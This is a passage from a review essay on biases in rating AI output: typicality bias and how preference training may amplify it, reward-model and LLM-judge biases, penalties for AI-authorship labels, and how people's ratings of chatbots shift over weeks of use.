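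In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce text that was less predictable but just as good, using Zephyr, a small open model. They raised the model's temperature setting, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The resulting stories were less predictable than the ordinary ones in 19 of 20 pairs. The researchers then read four of the pairs without knowing which story was which. They gave the ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the high-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. One story described a river that hadn't existed for centuries, then suggested a paragraph later that someone had erased it from the map.

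Nik Khah and Bahreini also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Across both methods, they thought the more predictable story was better in six of eight pairs. The sample was tiny, with two raters, and they had chosen four of the pairs for their large differences. The result is still a useful warning about α, because raters who cared only about coherence would have made much the same choices.

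Zhang and colleagues attribute typicality bias partly to mere exposure and processing fluency, but no one varied the raters' exposure in these datasets. Text that is familiar to a particular rater may also differ from text that is typical of the internet. A tax lawyer, for example, may have read a thousand clauses to which a base model would assign low probability. In Cutting's study of Impressionist paintings, students' preferences correlated with how often books had reproduced a picture, not with how typical it was.

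The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that raters choose more typical text more often, even when they rate the responses equally correct, but only moderate evidence of a bias. It provides no evidence on whether raters would come to like unusual text if they read more of it.

### Novel wording in fiction

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers read passages of fiction closely and judge individual expressions. Half the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker* and half from two open AI models. The writers recorded whether each expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was original. The researchers counted an expression as creative if it passed all three tests, and collected 8,618 of these judgements. They also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in the trillions of tokens used to train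 the models.

An increase of one standard deviation in the rarity of an expression's wording roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge it creative. But writers did not class the rarest quarter of expressions as creative in about 91% of their judgements. Some creative expressions used quite ordinary wording, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

In the open models' passages, rarer wording was less likely to fit its context, but the human fiction showed no such relationship. A rater who has learned to distrust odd phrases in AI writing may therefore be right more often than not, at least with models like these. That distrust would be misplaced with a model that used unusual language as well as a good novelist does.

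Saakyan and colleagues also compared the preferences of experts and the public. They had GPT-5 count the novel expressions in pairs of passages, then tested whether the counts predicted which passage people preferred. Among expert writers, a one-unit rise in the standardised difference in counts multiplied the odds of preference by 1.88. In votes from the public site LMArena, the figure was 1.24, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

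The experts' apparently stronger preference for novelty could come from the texts rather than the readers. The experts chose between a trained writer's imitation of a famous author and an AI's imitation, whereas the public chose between two AI texts. Neither group showed a dislike of novelty, but this does not necessarily contradict a positive α. GPT-5's task was to find expressions that strike a reader as original, and text can be improbable without containing any. HelpSteer's annotators were also rating helpfulness, not literary merit.

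### How training could amplify the preference

Suppose that α really is positive. Zhang and colleagues show that training would then make a model's output more concentrated than the raters' preference alone might suggest. Developers adjust the model to earn high rewards but subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. Mathematicians know the best solution to this problem:

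π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Now replace r with the formula that includes typicality. The term exp(α log π_ref/β) is the same as π_ref to the power α/β, and the noise term cancels because it is equal for all responses to a request. This leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

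If α is zero, γ is 1 and equally good responses keep their original proportions. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so the common responses become more common and the rare ones rarer. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes the effect stronger.

In an invented case with γ = 2, a base model tells one joke 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time. Squaring 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives about 94% and 6%. The second joke is now less than a third as common as before, although nobody thought it was worse. If it had started at 1%, it would have fallen to about 0.01%, or one answer in 10,000.

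Typicality bias can also hold back an unusual answer that is better than the typical one. Let α and β both be 0.5, which again makes γ equal to 2, and suppose that raters without the bias would choose the 20% answer over the 80% answer two times in three. Training on their choices would raise its share from 20% to 50%. Raters with the bias choose it only half the time, because the bias exactly cancels its advantage, so training on their choices leaves its share at 20%. Future raters then see the answer less often than they would have without the bias, which gives them fewer chances to get used to it.

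### Per token or per response

The estimate of 0.57 has to be converted before it can be used in this formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the whole response. The log-probability of the whole response is that average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the estimate has to be divided by the number of tokens.

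The average HelpSteer response is 497 characters long, or roughly 110 tokens, so the converted α is about 0.005. If β is 0.1, for example, the unconverted α gives a γ of 6.7, which changes the probabilities of two equally good answers from 80% and 20% to 99.99% and 0.01%. The converted α gives a γ of about 1.05, which changes them to 81% and 19%.

The narrowing would be larger with a weaker penalty. With β at 0.01, the converted γ is about 1.5 and the split is 89% to 11%. The narrowing would also be larger for short outputs, if the estimate applies to them at all. For a joke of 15 tokens and a β of 0.1, γ is about 1.4. Because responses vary in length, no single γ applies to all of them.

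This correction doesn't change the conclusion that typicality bias pushes a model towards common answers. But the estimates don't show that the push is strong enough to cause mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs.

### Other causes of narrow output

If raters' taste were the main cause, models should lose most of their variety when they train on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. They generated 16 outputs per request on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

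| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preference pairs | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |

Both versions lost more variety when they learned to imitate example answers, before they had seen any preference pairs. The Think version learned from only two other AI models, which may explain its larger loss. Preference training also reduced variety in Instruct, but a GPT model had judged some of the pairs, so human taste can't explain all of that loss. On one set of programming problems, most of the decline was harmless because it came from wrong answers disappearing.

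*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The penalty can also narrow output. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues mathematically that if β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal solution, training can collapse onto a few outputs even when the reward depends only on whether an answer is valid.

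Researchers also disagree about how uniform AI output has become. *Artifical Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the results formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the rest contained many different images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also point out that any two answers to the same request will be fairly similar, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. The shared request did not explain all of the similarity they found.

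Trained models may still be able to produce the unusual answers. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of them by asking for several responses with their probabilities instead of one response. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. More capable models benefited more, which may be why a related request failed in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment with Zephyr. They asked for stories that the model would write less than 10% of the time, and got stories as predictable as before.

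### Reward models and common words

Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, so a tendency to score common text highly could come entirely from the base model and not from the raters.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in ten open reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary (at least 128,000) as an answer. They did the same for the "best" and "worst" thing. More frequent English words got significantly higher scores in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst".

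Common words tend to be pleasant, which might explain the first two results. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was, the relationship remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They compare the pattern to the mere-exposure effect and suspect that it comes from the base models. The evidence is uneven and covers single words rather than essays, but it shows that a reward model can favour familiar words for reasons that need not involve human raters.

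Reward models can also exaggerate tendencies in the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, then compared reward models' choices with people's. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Modest imbalances like these may be enough for a model to learn a rule that people would not endorse.

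The preference for typical text matters most when responses are about equally good, because they then differ little in usefulness. *Artificial Hivemind* found that reward models and model judges agree less with human ratings in those cases.

### Language models as judges

Developers also ask ordinary language models to judge outputs, which is cheaper than paying people. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared such judges with human ones. Nearly all the models gave better evaluations to text with lower perplexity, meaning they could predict it more easily, and perplexity affected their choices more than people's. Models find their own text easy to predict, which might explain why they often favour it.

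Later studies only partly support that explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that adjusting for predictability removed 61% of the advantage that judges gave to models from their own family. The paper leaves open whether predictability caused the advantage, because something else could make a response both easier to predict and better in the judge's view. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programming answers among the most predictable quarter of outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues and found no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality and the judges' severity.

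In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini investigated whether training that makes a model write more predictably also makes the same model reward predictable writing. That would be a serious problem for developers, because a model that learned to write more originally would not be rewarded for it. They used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each model wrote short stories at every stage of its training. Each also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

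The models' stories became more predictable with training. Measured by a base model from the other family, surprisal per token fell by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and 24 to 25% for Zephyr's. When the question was which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point in the central estimate, though the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The experiment used only ten story prompts, and the stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so it can't show whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories when quality is equal.

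When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic test that both base models had passed. The test paired a story with the same words in random order, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A high creativity score from such a judge is therefore not good evidence that it has overcome a bias against the unusual.

### Typical images that are wrong

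Automatic metrics for images can favour typical images even when they are plainly incorrect. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built pairs of AI-generated images in which typicality and correctness conflict. One request is for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect image shows a cat, a much more typical animal, with the branch wrong. The correct and incorrect images scored almost the same on automatic measures of visual quality.

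People chose the correct image 91% of the time for animals, 86% for images of people and 82% for objects. CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how well an image matches a text, chose it only 25 to 32% of the time, and PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences, 31 to 34%. A metric that couldn't count branches would be right about half the time by chance, so scores this low suggest that typicality biased these metrics towards the wrong image.

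GPT-5's accuracy of 51 to 56% is harder to interpret, because it may have missed the detail rather than favoured the typical image, and Roy and colleagues counted ties as errors. The people in the study were asked a precise question about which image better matched the request. They might have chosen the cat more often if asked which image they liked.

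## Beliefs about machine authorship

People can also rate an output lower because they think a machine made it. This effect is easy to mistake for a reaction to unfamiliarity, because raters often suspect that a strange output came from a machine.

A penalty for machine origin and a reaction to unfamiliarity have different causes. The penalty depends on what the rater believes about the author, so it should disappear if the rater learns that a person made the work. The reaction to unfamiliarity depends on the features of the output and on what the rater has encountered before. Suppose a listener gives 2 out of 5 to an audiobook with a peculiar, flat narrator. If the listener objects to synthetic voices on principle, learning that the narrator is a human actor should raise the score. If the voice is simply strange to the listener, learning this shouldn't raise the score much, but a few hours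 of listening might.

### Same work, different stated author

Researchers measure the penalty with label experiments, in which people see the same work but are told different things about who made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-generated paintings. They randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created", separately for each person. Ratings were higher under the human label on all four questions, by 0.17 standard deviations for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for monetary value.

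Anything odd about a painting was equally odd under both labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. The pattern across the questions also suggests the label mostly affects what people think a work means or deserves. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) pooled many such experiments and similarly found small effects on perception and emotion and a moderate one on meaning.

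Weak evidence suggests that the penalty for an AI label is larger for familiar kinds of work than for strange ones, which is the opposite of what one might expect if the penalty were really a reaction to strangeness. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the label affected liking more for paintings of recognisable things than for abstract ones. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which naming an AI composer lowered people's liking for classical excerpts but not consistently for electronic ones. People may object most when a machine seems to have done something they think of as human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) mentions another experiment, with 565 people, in which an AI label made identical paintings seem less novel. Asking raters how novel an output is therefore won't cleanly separate the effect of strangeness from the effect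 of believing a machine made it, because their answer depends on who they think made it.

The penalty for disclosing AI use is usually modest. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Telling people that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

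Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people each read one of two very short stories and found no reliable penalty for an AI label. The average score was 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name and 4.52 with an AI's. This drop of about 4% doesn't contradict the larger set of experiments, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. The stories with no author line scored lowest, at 4.37, which is a reason not to read much into the order. The label had a much clearer effect on how much effort readers imagined. They estimated that the human had spent 148 minutes on the story and the AI 6 minutes, and readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

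Label experiments have their own limits. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a rating given after the fact can't show whether the label changed what people saw or only what they were willing to say. Most of these experiments also use only human work or only AI work, so they can't measure whether the two differ. Outside the laboratory, people often have no trustworthy label and must guess the source.

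### Favourites in the AI Art Turing Test

In 2024, more than 11,000 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to tell which of 50 pictures were made by humans and which by AI. Twenty-six were AI-generated. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. At the end, participants were also asked to name their favourite picture.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged who made it. They called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Some people say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look more human to everybody, so Chen and colleagues allowed for both with the model

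H = βF + α + γ + ε

where H is 1 if a person judged a picture human-made and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite. The term α is the person's general tendency to answer "human", γ is the picture's general tendency to get that answer, and ε is the remainder. The estimate of β was 0.221. In other words, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite.

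People believed their favourite pictures were human-made more often than other viewers did, both when the pictures were human-made (87% against 65%, a difference of 22.4 points) and when they were AI-generated (68% against 46%, a difference of 21.8 points). Because the two differences were so similar, good taste and an ability to recognise human art don't explain the pattern. The relationship between favouring a picture and believing it was human-made was positive for all 50 pictures, and just as strong among people who had seen none of them before.

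Familiarity with human art made little difference to people's tendency to call their favourite picture human-made. People who described art as their job or greatest passion were 22.8 points more likely to do so, compared with 20.0 points for people with no familiarity, even though they identified more of the pictures correctly (67% compared with 59%).

Familiarity with AI art may matter more. The figure was 21.8 points for people who had almost none, 18.0 for those who regularly made or critiqued AI images, and 7.4 for those who called AI art their job or greatest passion. The last group had only 63 people, so its figure is very uncertain, although its difference from everyone else was statistically significant. The survey can't show whether experience or enthusiasm explains the difference. People who devote themselves to AI art presumably like it, and the relationship was also weaker among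 people with a high opinion of AI art (16.6 points) than among those who loathed it (24.8).

Participants in the AI Art Turing Test who loathed AI art still chose an AI-generated favourite 47% of the time, and 80% of those who did so believed a human had made it. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* notes that they aren't necessarily hypocrites, since they may be tired of seeing bad AI images in one recognisable style, most of which the test left out.

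### When the AI version is the familiar one

An experiment with poetry shows that AI output is not always the unfamiliar item in a comparison. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported it in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Participants rated ten poems, five by ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now several generations old, and five by poets including Chaucer, Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. The 230 people who were told nothing about who wrote the poems gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18. They also guessed "human-written" more often for the AI poems than for the human poems.

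Porter and Machery suggested that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. In a companion experiment, participants more often complained that a poem didn't make sense when it was written by a human than by AI. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but has a much lower opinion of the poems. Almost all the AI poems have a regular metre, and most consist of four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. They use easy vocabulary and contain no literary allusions. Davis calls the human poems "rather difficult and spiky" and suspects that Kipling or Dorothy Parker would have done better with these readers than Eliot did. To someone who rarely reads poetry, a rhyming stanza about love is probably much more familiar than a page of Eliot, so any penalty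 for strangeness would have lowered the scores of the human poems.

Porter and Machery also told other participants that a named poet, or an AI program, had written the poems. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, naming a poet rather than an AI raised the quality ratings by 0.81 points. So an accessible style could raise the AI poems' scores while knowledge of their origin lowered them. (The 0.81 is more than a penalty for AI, because it includes whatever credit people give to a name like Shakespeare.)

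*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Czech poetry with a newer model. The researchers cut existing poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write another stanza, and showed 126 Czech speakers either the AI's stanza or the poet's own. Participants guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They liked the AI stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on average against 1.4 for the poets' stanzas, on a scale from 0 to 4. But stanzas they believed were AI-written averaged only 1.0, while those they believed were human-written averaged 2.3.

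The model often made the poems more conventional. One modern poem, in free verse, describes two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of jellyfish. The AI continued it in rhyme, with time stopping as the speaker looked into someone's eyes. Participants thought the AI's continuations of modern poems made more sense than the poets' (2.49 against 1.61). They were also worst at identifying who wrote the modern poems, getting only 40% right. Most participants were students or acquaintances of the researchers, and few were experts, so readers who know contemporary Czech verse might have reacted differently.

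In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that this conventionality follows from how developers train language models. They describe kitsch as competent but conventional work that appeals to stock emotions and has little artistic value. Learning to predict text favours common continuations, and training on human preferences then rewards whatever most people like, so both steps push the model towards work with high processing fluency.

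Klinge and colleagues took ten prize-winning short stories and had GPT-4o write a new story from a summary of each one's premise. The 101 participants did not know which stories were AI-written. They enjoyed the AI story more than the original in 67% of their choices and found it kitschier in 59.5%. The kitsch figure was 85% among participants who thought of kitsch as emotionally charged, but 32% among those who thought of it as bad art.

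The experiment supports the claim that readers find these AI stories sentimental and enjoy them. It gives much less support to the larger claim that models will almost inevitably produce kitsch, because it used one model and a plain request, and the developers of a different model could reward something other than immediate appeal. These ratings also couldn't establish the third part of the definition, a lack of artistic value.

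These studies show that AI-made work is not necessarily unfamiliar to raters. Raters with little experience of a field may rate the AI's version higher because it is more familiar to them.

### Whether the belief or the dislike comes first

Marklová and colleagues could not tell whether people disliked poems because they thought an AI had written them, or thought an AI had written them because they disliked them. Label experiments show that the belief can cause dislike, since the researchers supply the belief, but they don't test whether disliking a poem leads people to think an AI wrote it.

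The poetry data offer some evidence for it. Participants who received no information rated each poem before they guessed its author. Chen and colleagues compared ratings by the same person, allowing for how human each poem seemed to everyone, and found that each extra point of rated quality went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" guess. The increase was nearly identical for AI and human poems.

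Some people cite their enjoyment of a work as a reason for thinking a human made it. Visitors to the AI Art Turing Test could explain their answers for six of the pictures. When they mentioned a picture's merit, such as its "gorgeous composition", they answered "human" 80% of the time, compared with only 22% when they called it generic, soulless or something similar. But only 1.7% of the explanations included such praise, while 13.9% mentioned technical clues such as hands.

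Readers who are asked to rate a poem before saying who wrote it may still have guessed the authorship before forming their rating, because they can suspect a machine by the second line. People may also want their rating and their guess about authorship to agree. An earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues randomised the order of the questions for 65 people and found the same relationship between the answers in either order. Something else could also cause both answers. For example, a viewer who senses an intention behind a picture might both like it more and think that a person made it.

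Participants rated poems they guessed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they guessed were AI-written, about the same as the 0.81-point effect of naming a poet. If belief were the only influence, we would expect guesses to have a smaller effect than labels, because a guess is less certain than being told and doesn't come with a famous name. The similar effects might mean that liking a poem also makes people more likely to guess that a human wrote it.

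A weakness of this argument is that the guessers knew they might be reading a mixture of human and AI poems, while people in each labelled group believed that all ten came from the same kind of author. Beliefs about authorship may matter more when people expect a mixture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* mentions an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing both kinds.

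Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help show whether enjoyment shapes beliefs about authorship or the reverse. Researchers would give viewers an unrelated source of pleasure, then draw some viewers' attention to it. If people treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, those viewers should rely on their enjoyment less, which would weaken the link between enjoyment and belief in a human maker. If belief alone drives enjoyment, the link should barely change. Until someone runs the experiment, the most reasonable reading is that both processes operate. A rater who writes "sounds like AI" next to a low score may be expressing a prejudice or may mean that the work is dull.

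### Hiding the author

Blinding withholds the author's identity from raters so that a stated label can't affect their scores. It works well when raters don't suspect machine authorship. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people compared moral judgements written by humans and by an AI. When the researchers then asked who had written the judgements, only 2.5% correctly said that some came from a non-human source. Most thought undergraduates had written them.

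Blinding raters to authorship doesn't remove the effects of unfamiliarity, and it stops working as they learn to recognise an AI style. Davis found that a simple rule, based on a few common rhyme schemes and forms, correctly sorted about 88% of the poems in Porter and Machery's collection. The participants evidently didn't know the rule, but experienced users of AI often pick up such signs. The organiser of the AI Art Turing Test had to leave out most images in the house style of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because everyone would have recognised them. Even so, professional artists who hated AI art got 68% right.

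The damage depends on how much more often raters suspect one kind of output than the other. If a belief in machine origin lowers a score by d, it adds

d × (s_new − s_familiar)

to the gap between the two kinds, where each s is the share of raters who hold that belief. Take d to be 0.3 points. If the new outputs carry an AI label and the familiar ones a human label, the penalty accounts for the full 0.3. If raters are blind and suspect both kinds equally often, it accounts for nothing. But if 90% of raters recognise the new kind as AI and only 20% suspect the familiar kind, it still accounts for 0.21, or nearly a third of the 0.7 gap in the earlier example. When raters know that every output comes from an AI, as they do on sites that compare chatbots, the two shares are equal and the penalty should largely cancel out.

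Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the author after scoring. Using those guesses to correct the scores is riskier. If raters guess "AI" partly because an output is poor, comparing only outputs that received the same guess removes some of the real difference in quality along with the effect of prejudice.

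## How ratings of AI systems change over weeks of use

Experiments with made-up words and paintings show that repeated exposure can change how much people like something. Ratings of a chatbot can change for more reasons, because people also talk to it and get help from it. Someone who uses one every day gets used to its manner, learns what it is good for and may grow attached to it. To measure the change, researchers need the same people to rate the same system for weeks, which is difficult with commercial chatbots because their developers keep altering them.

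### A chatbot that stayed the same for four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by running their own chatbots. They enrolled 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each person talked to one version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each of the 20 conversations, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100.

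The five versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm ones, which Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking, joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The cold ones, called relationship-avoiding, behaved more like tools. The researchers produced this range with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's replies in one direction when added to its internal calculations. They added the vector at full or half strength for the two warm versions, subtracted it for the two cold ones and left it out of the fifth.

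A user might have overridden a written instruction to be cold simply by asking the chatbot to be friendlier, but the steering vector kept working in tests of such requests. It also had little effect on ability, as the steered versions scored within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model on most of 12 standard tests. Differences in the ratings therefore mostly reflect the chatbots' manner.

The study randomly assigned each person a version, a conversation topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made no difference to these ratings.

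In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 in total. The rise therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. On a 1-to-5 scale, the lead would have shrunk from 0.44 to 0.16 points.

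A developer who relied on the first session would have correctly picked the more engaging versions but overestimated their lasting lead almost threefold. If the warm versions had started only 5 points ahead, the same trends would have put them about 2 points behind by the end, and the developer would have made the wrong choice. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing.

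On average, people rated the warm versions only 0.2 points more helpful than the cold ones, well within the margin of error. This gap did not change reliably over the month, even though liking shifted.

Ratings of usefulness aren't always stable. Among people who discussed personal matters, helpfulness ratings fell by 0.28 points a session relative to those of people who discussed policy, or about 5 points over the month. Ratings of engagingness and likeability fell more slowly, by 0.22 and 0.20 points a session relative to the policy group. People may have tired of the advice, or they may have tried it and found that it didn't help.

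People's behavior can also show a gap between enjoyment and practical benefit. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without an AI coach. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app and reported enjoying exercise more, but they did not clearly exercise more.

### Did people get used to the colder versions?

The rise in ratings of the cold versions looks like acclimatisation, since the same people gave higher scores to a chatbot that had not changed. Coldness was probably somewhat strange to them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was warmer than the unsteered Llama. The rise can't be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, because the researchers did not select people for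 giving low scores.

But random assignment only guarantees that the chatbots' manner caused the difference between the two trends, 0.36 points a session. Anything that affected all ratings equally would have shifted both trends. If boredom with the study lowered all ratings by 0.10 a session, then familiarity raised ratings of the cold versions by 0.29 a session, and fading novelty lowered ratings of the warm ones by only 0.07. If practice at talking to chatbots raised all ratings by 0.19 a session, then familiarity did not raise ratings of the cold versions at all, and fading novelty lowered ratings of the warm ones by 0.36.

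The unsteered version doesn't settle the matter, because people had to get used to it too. The comparison group doesn't settle it either, because its members had no second conversation to rate and people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. This group was 1,506 other people who had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Kirk and colleagues used it to study how daily use affects wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

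Participants may also have learned to have better conversations. They picked their subjects from a menu of 25, so someone with a terse chatbot could learn which subjects suited it and which questions got good answers. The later conversations would then have deserved higher ratings. Participants' point of comparison may also have changed, from ChatGPT at first to the previous day's session by the end, when they rated the cold versions.

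The most likely explanation is that people got used to the colder manner, which, with some help from better conversations, raised their ratings by a few points out of 100. It is unclear how much further ratings would have risen, because the analysis fitted straight lines, which can't show whether the rise had levelled off by the twentieth session or was the first half of an inverted U. Across all five versions, liking rose over the month for 59% of participants and fell for 41%.

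### Usefulness over five days and fatigue over five years

In a shorter experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a third's received neither. Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence each rose by 0.14 points per session. The rise was similar in all three groups, so it didn't depend on the chatbot having this information about the user.

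Ratings of the replies' appropriateness did not change. This is some evidence that people weren't simply giving higher numbers every day, although appropriateness may have had less room to rise. People may have been discovering what the chatbot could do for them, and five days might be long enough for that to show. The topic also changed daily, and later topics may have suited the chatbot better. All three groups used a chatbot every day, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

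In one result, a reaction to something strange does seem to wear off. After the first session, people whose chatbot had the survey profile were 0.39 points less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. About half of this gap had closed by the fifth session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know the user may feel intrusive at first. But people whose chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations were nearly as reluctant on the first day, when there was no earlier conversation to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that the different instructions they gave the personalised chatbots may explain the reluctance.

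Over years, it becomes harder to tell what people are reacting to. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed a group of Chinese digital painters, initially 17, every year from 2021 to 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, the painters' average attitude to using AI in creative work was 2.2 in 2021, 1.2 in 2022, 5.1 in 2023, 8.1 in 2024 and 7.6 in 2025. The painters used words like "ugly" and "trash" 155 times in the 2022 interviews and 34 times in the 2023 interviews.

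This change isn't strictly acclimatisation, because the image generators improved greatly in the meantime, as the painters themselves said. They also described pressure from colleagues and clients to use AI. A painter whose employer expects AI sketches has reasons unrelated to their appearance to think better of them.

In the interviews from 2023 and 2024, painters were excited about the tools, and some were amazed by what they could do. By 2025 several were tired of AI images. One called them "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling", and another complained that they all started to look the same. The excitement fits the definition of a novelty effect, a temporary rise in interest because something is new, and the fatigue could be habituation.

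The fatigue could also be an accurate judgement. Repetition shows only across many images, so even a skilled rater can't detect it from one. If a generator keeps producing the same lighting and the same faces, its thousandth image may be as good as its first on any ordinary scale, but people will still have good reason to be tired of it. A decline in ratings after long use can therefore reveal a real deficiency that early ratings missed.

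### How dropout can imitate acclimatisation

People who dislike a system tend to stop using it, and then they stop rating it. Suppose 100 people try a new kind of output, and 55 give it a 4 while 45 give it a 2. The average is 3.1. If 30 of the people who gave it a 2 leave, the average among the remaining 70 is about 3.6. Nobody has changed their mind, but on a chart it would look as though people were getting used to the product.

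If everyone's opinion stays the same, the apparent rise is

share who left × (average rating by those who stayed − average rating by those who left)

Dropout alone is not a believable explanation for the 3.6-point rise in ratings of the cold versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. About 9% of the people who began conversations did not reach the end, and this share did not differ between versions. To produce that rise, the people who left would have to have rated the cold versions about 41 points lower than the people who stayed.

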